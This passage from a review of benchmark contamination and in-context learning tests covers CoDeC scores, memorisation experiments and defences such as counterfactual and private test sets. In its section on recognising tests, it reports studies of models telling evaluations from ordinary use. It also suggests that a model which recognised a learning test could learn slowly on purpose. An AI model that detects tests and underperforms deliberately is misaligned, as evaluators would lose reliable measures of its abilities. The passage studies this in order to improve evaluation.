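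Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 per cent as a warning, those from 60 to 80 as ambiguous, and lower ones as no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing models on the same dataset, which can give a different result. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, found that Qwen3-4B scored 45.9 per cent on MATH and 28.2 per cent on GSM8K, an older set of school problems. Both scores are below 60, so by the first method they are no evidence of contamination. But Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both tests, scored 14.9 and 1.3 per cent, which suggests that Qwen had seen this material or something very like it.

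Several things can mislead the method:

- A high score does not prove that the dataset was in the training data. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not trained on.
- A very diverse dataset can reach 60 per cent unseen, because a random text from it is little more than noise. A dataset of near-identical texts scores low even if the model trained on it, because each copy helps to predict the next.
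- Unfamiliar labels or spacing lower the score for a memorised dataset, because the extra text then shows the model the new layout.
- GPT-OSS 20B scored over 99 per cent on every dataset. OpenAI had trained it so heavily for conversation that it kept trying to end the text and start a reply.

Larger models also tend to score lower. A 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model scored below 20 per cent on every test, while a 4-billion-parameter one scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to bigger models relying less on memorisation. But the largest model they could check against known training data had 56 billion parameters, so the lower scores may instead reflect a method that is less sensitive to contamination in very large models.

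### Why earlier exposure can help or hinder

An older experiment seems to show the opposite of CoDeC. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the beginning of an item from a dataset and asked it to finish the item word for word. With no examples in the prompt, it completed 11 to 16.5 per cent of items exactly or nearly exactly, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 other completed items as examples, it did so for 18 to 63.5 per cent. The examples helped almost as much without their labels, so the model did not need to learn from them which label went with which text.

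Golchin and colleagues then compared memorisation with GPT-4's accuracy on each dataset's task, such as classifying questions. On three datasets, both rose as the number of examples increased, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 between them. On the fourth, where memorisation never passed 24 per cent, the correlation was −0.30. The apparent learning from examples might therefore be recall that the examples trigger.

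The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on five prompt lengths and any two measures that improve with more examples will correlate strongly. Some of the "memorised" text was easy to guess. In one dataset, GPT-4 had to continue "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" with "Pete is very successful". A model could learn from a few examples that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name, and so could sometimes complete the item without having seen it. The finding that GPT-4 was more accurate on the items it could reproduce is more direct evidence, although those items may also have been easier.

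The two experiments are compatible because the model starts with different information in each. GPT-4 needed information about which text to recall and in what form, and the examples supplied it. In CoDeC, the model is already reading the memorised text, so another text isn't needed to identify it and can only interfere. The effect of earlier exposure therefore depends on what information the model still needs when it is given the examples.

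| What the model already has | What examples add | Likely start of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The task, but no sign that the prompt calls for it | Which task to do | Low, then a quick rise |
| The dataset itself, in a recognisable form | Little, and possibly interference | High, then flat or falling |
| The format, but not the content | The content | Low, then a rise with little time lost on the format |
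| Almost nothing related | Both format and content | Low for some time |
| An association that the examples contradict | A reason to abandon it | Below chance, then a slow rise |

Fine-tuning can follow the same patterns, as the delayed rise for languages with invented vocabularies showed. However, CoDeC measures confidence in a whole text, and accuracy on the answers may hold steady while that confidence falls. A flat curve could come from a model with nothing left to learn or from one that cannot learn the task. Measuring the starting level helps to tell these apart.

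### Recognising the test

A model can recognise the format of a test without having learned any of its answers. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example in which Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving one of the older ARC puzzles. People see these puzzles as coloured grids, but the model received grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

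This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, since nothing in the prompt links 3 with green. It does not show that the training data included the answer to that puzzle, which came from a private set. The foundation suspects that leading models were trained on synthetic puzzles similar to its own, a shortcut that could also work for its games. A developer can use a model to generate puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The model would then have less to learn from the worked examples in each new puzzle, and would appear to infer rules from very little evidence.

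Models can also recognise tests in general. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks as an agent. (Here 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

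Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models, 746 transcripts and questions chosen to bring out each model's ability. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. All three companies have since released stronger models, so current models may do better than these figures suggest.

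Some of the models' success could come from differences between the two sets of transcripts. About 76 per cent of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56 per cent of the ordinary ones. Calling every chat a test would give an AUC of about 0.60, which leaves most of the success unexplained. The writing style mattered as well. Six models judged transcripts of ordinary use, and all six rated those written by Claude models as less like tests than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

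Asking a model directly about testing, as these experiments do, may suggest a possibility it would not have considered unprompted. The results also depend on the model answering honestly. Models do sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, according to which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said during tests that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

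A test of learning speed may be especially easy to recognise. One of Li and colleagues' questions is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. In many learning tests, the experimenter plainly does, because they reveal the right answer after each attempt. Invented words and repeated questions are further clues. A model that recognised such a test could learn slowly on purpose.

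### What each defence leaves open

A model cannot have memorised answers about invented content until someone publishes that content, as happened with Klingon. But the format or method may still be familiar, so practice with similar material can help. Asking the same questions without the text, as Dou and colleagues did for CL-bench, shows whether a model already knew the content, but not whether it had practised on similar material. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to limit the effect of such practice by rejecting games that were too similar to each other or to existing video games.

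Counterfactual variants change a known question so that the memorised answer is wrong. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compares ways of editing a test and finds that small edits keep the results close to those of the original but give little protection against contamination, while large edits protect better but change what the test measures. Lan and colleagues changed the numbers and the wording but not the steps, which keeps the difficulty similar. However, a model that has memorised the method can still apply it, and would seem to learn it from very few examples.

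Senatorov and colleagues changed much more in GSM8K+, their version of the school problems. They kept the stories but redefined the four arithmetic operations for each problem, so that "+" might mean twice the first number minus the second. All five models they tested had a CoDeC score of zero on this version, including Falcon3-3B, which had scored 78 per cent on the original. Falcon can't have forgotten the stories. Its score more likely fell because seeing one example of the strange definitions made the next problem easier to predict. Knowing ordinary arithmetic also interferes with using the new rules, so a model may learn GSM8K+ slowly because of what it already knows.

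Using material published after a model's training stopped is simpler, and it keeps the questions natural. GSM1K shows how this can expose memorisation in older tests. But a recent question is not necessarily new in substance, since examiners reuse ideas and news stories follow familiar patterns. The MuSR results show that a model trained on old questions of one type can do much better on others of the same type. The material also stops being useful for newer models, so experimenters have to keep replacing it, and the replacements may differ in difficulty.

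Private test sets stay usable for longer, provided that the companies whose models take the test don't keep the questions. Privacy prevents models from memorising the exact questions, but developers can still train them on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends that private questions differ in kind from the public examples. Such a test measures generalization better, but low scores are harder to interpret because the model may have misunderstood an unfamiliar format. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions duplicate public material.

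Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model scores clearly above chance. For learning speed, an experimenter could teach the same invented rule in two formats, one common in training data and one made for the experiment. If a model learned the rule quickly in the common format but slowly in the new one, much of its speed would come from knowing the format. The experimenter would first have to show that the model could read both formats equally well, using a rule it already knew.

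None of these defences stops a model from recognising that it is being tested, and some make recognition more likely, because few real users ask about invented creatures or redefine addition. Questions from real conversations would be harder to recognise as tests, but they are also more likely to resemble something in the training data, so they may be easier to answer from memory.
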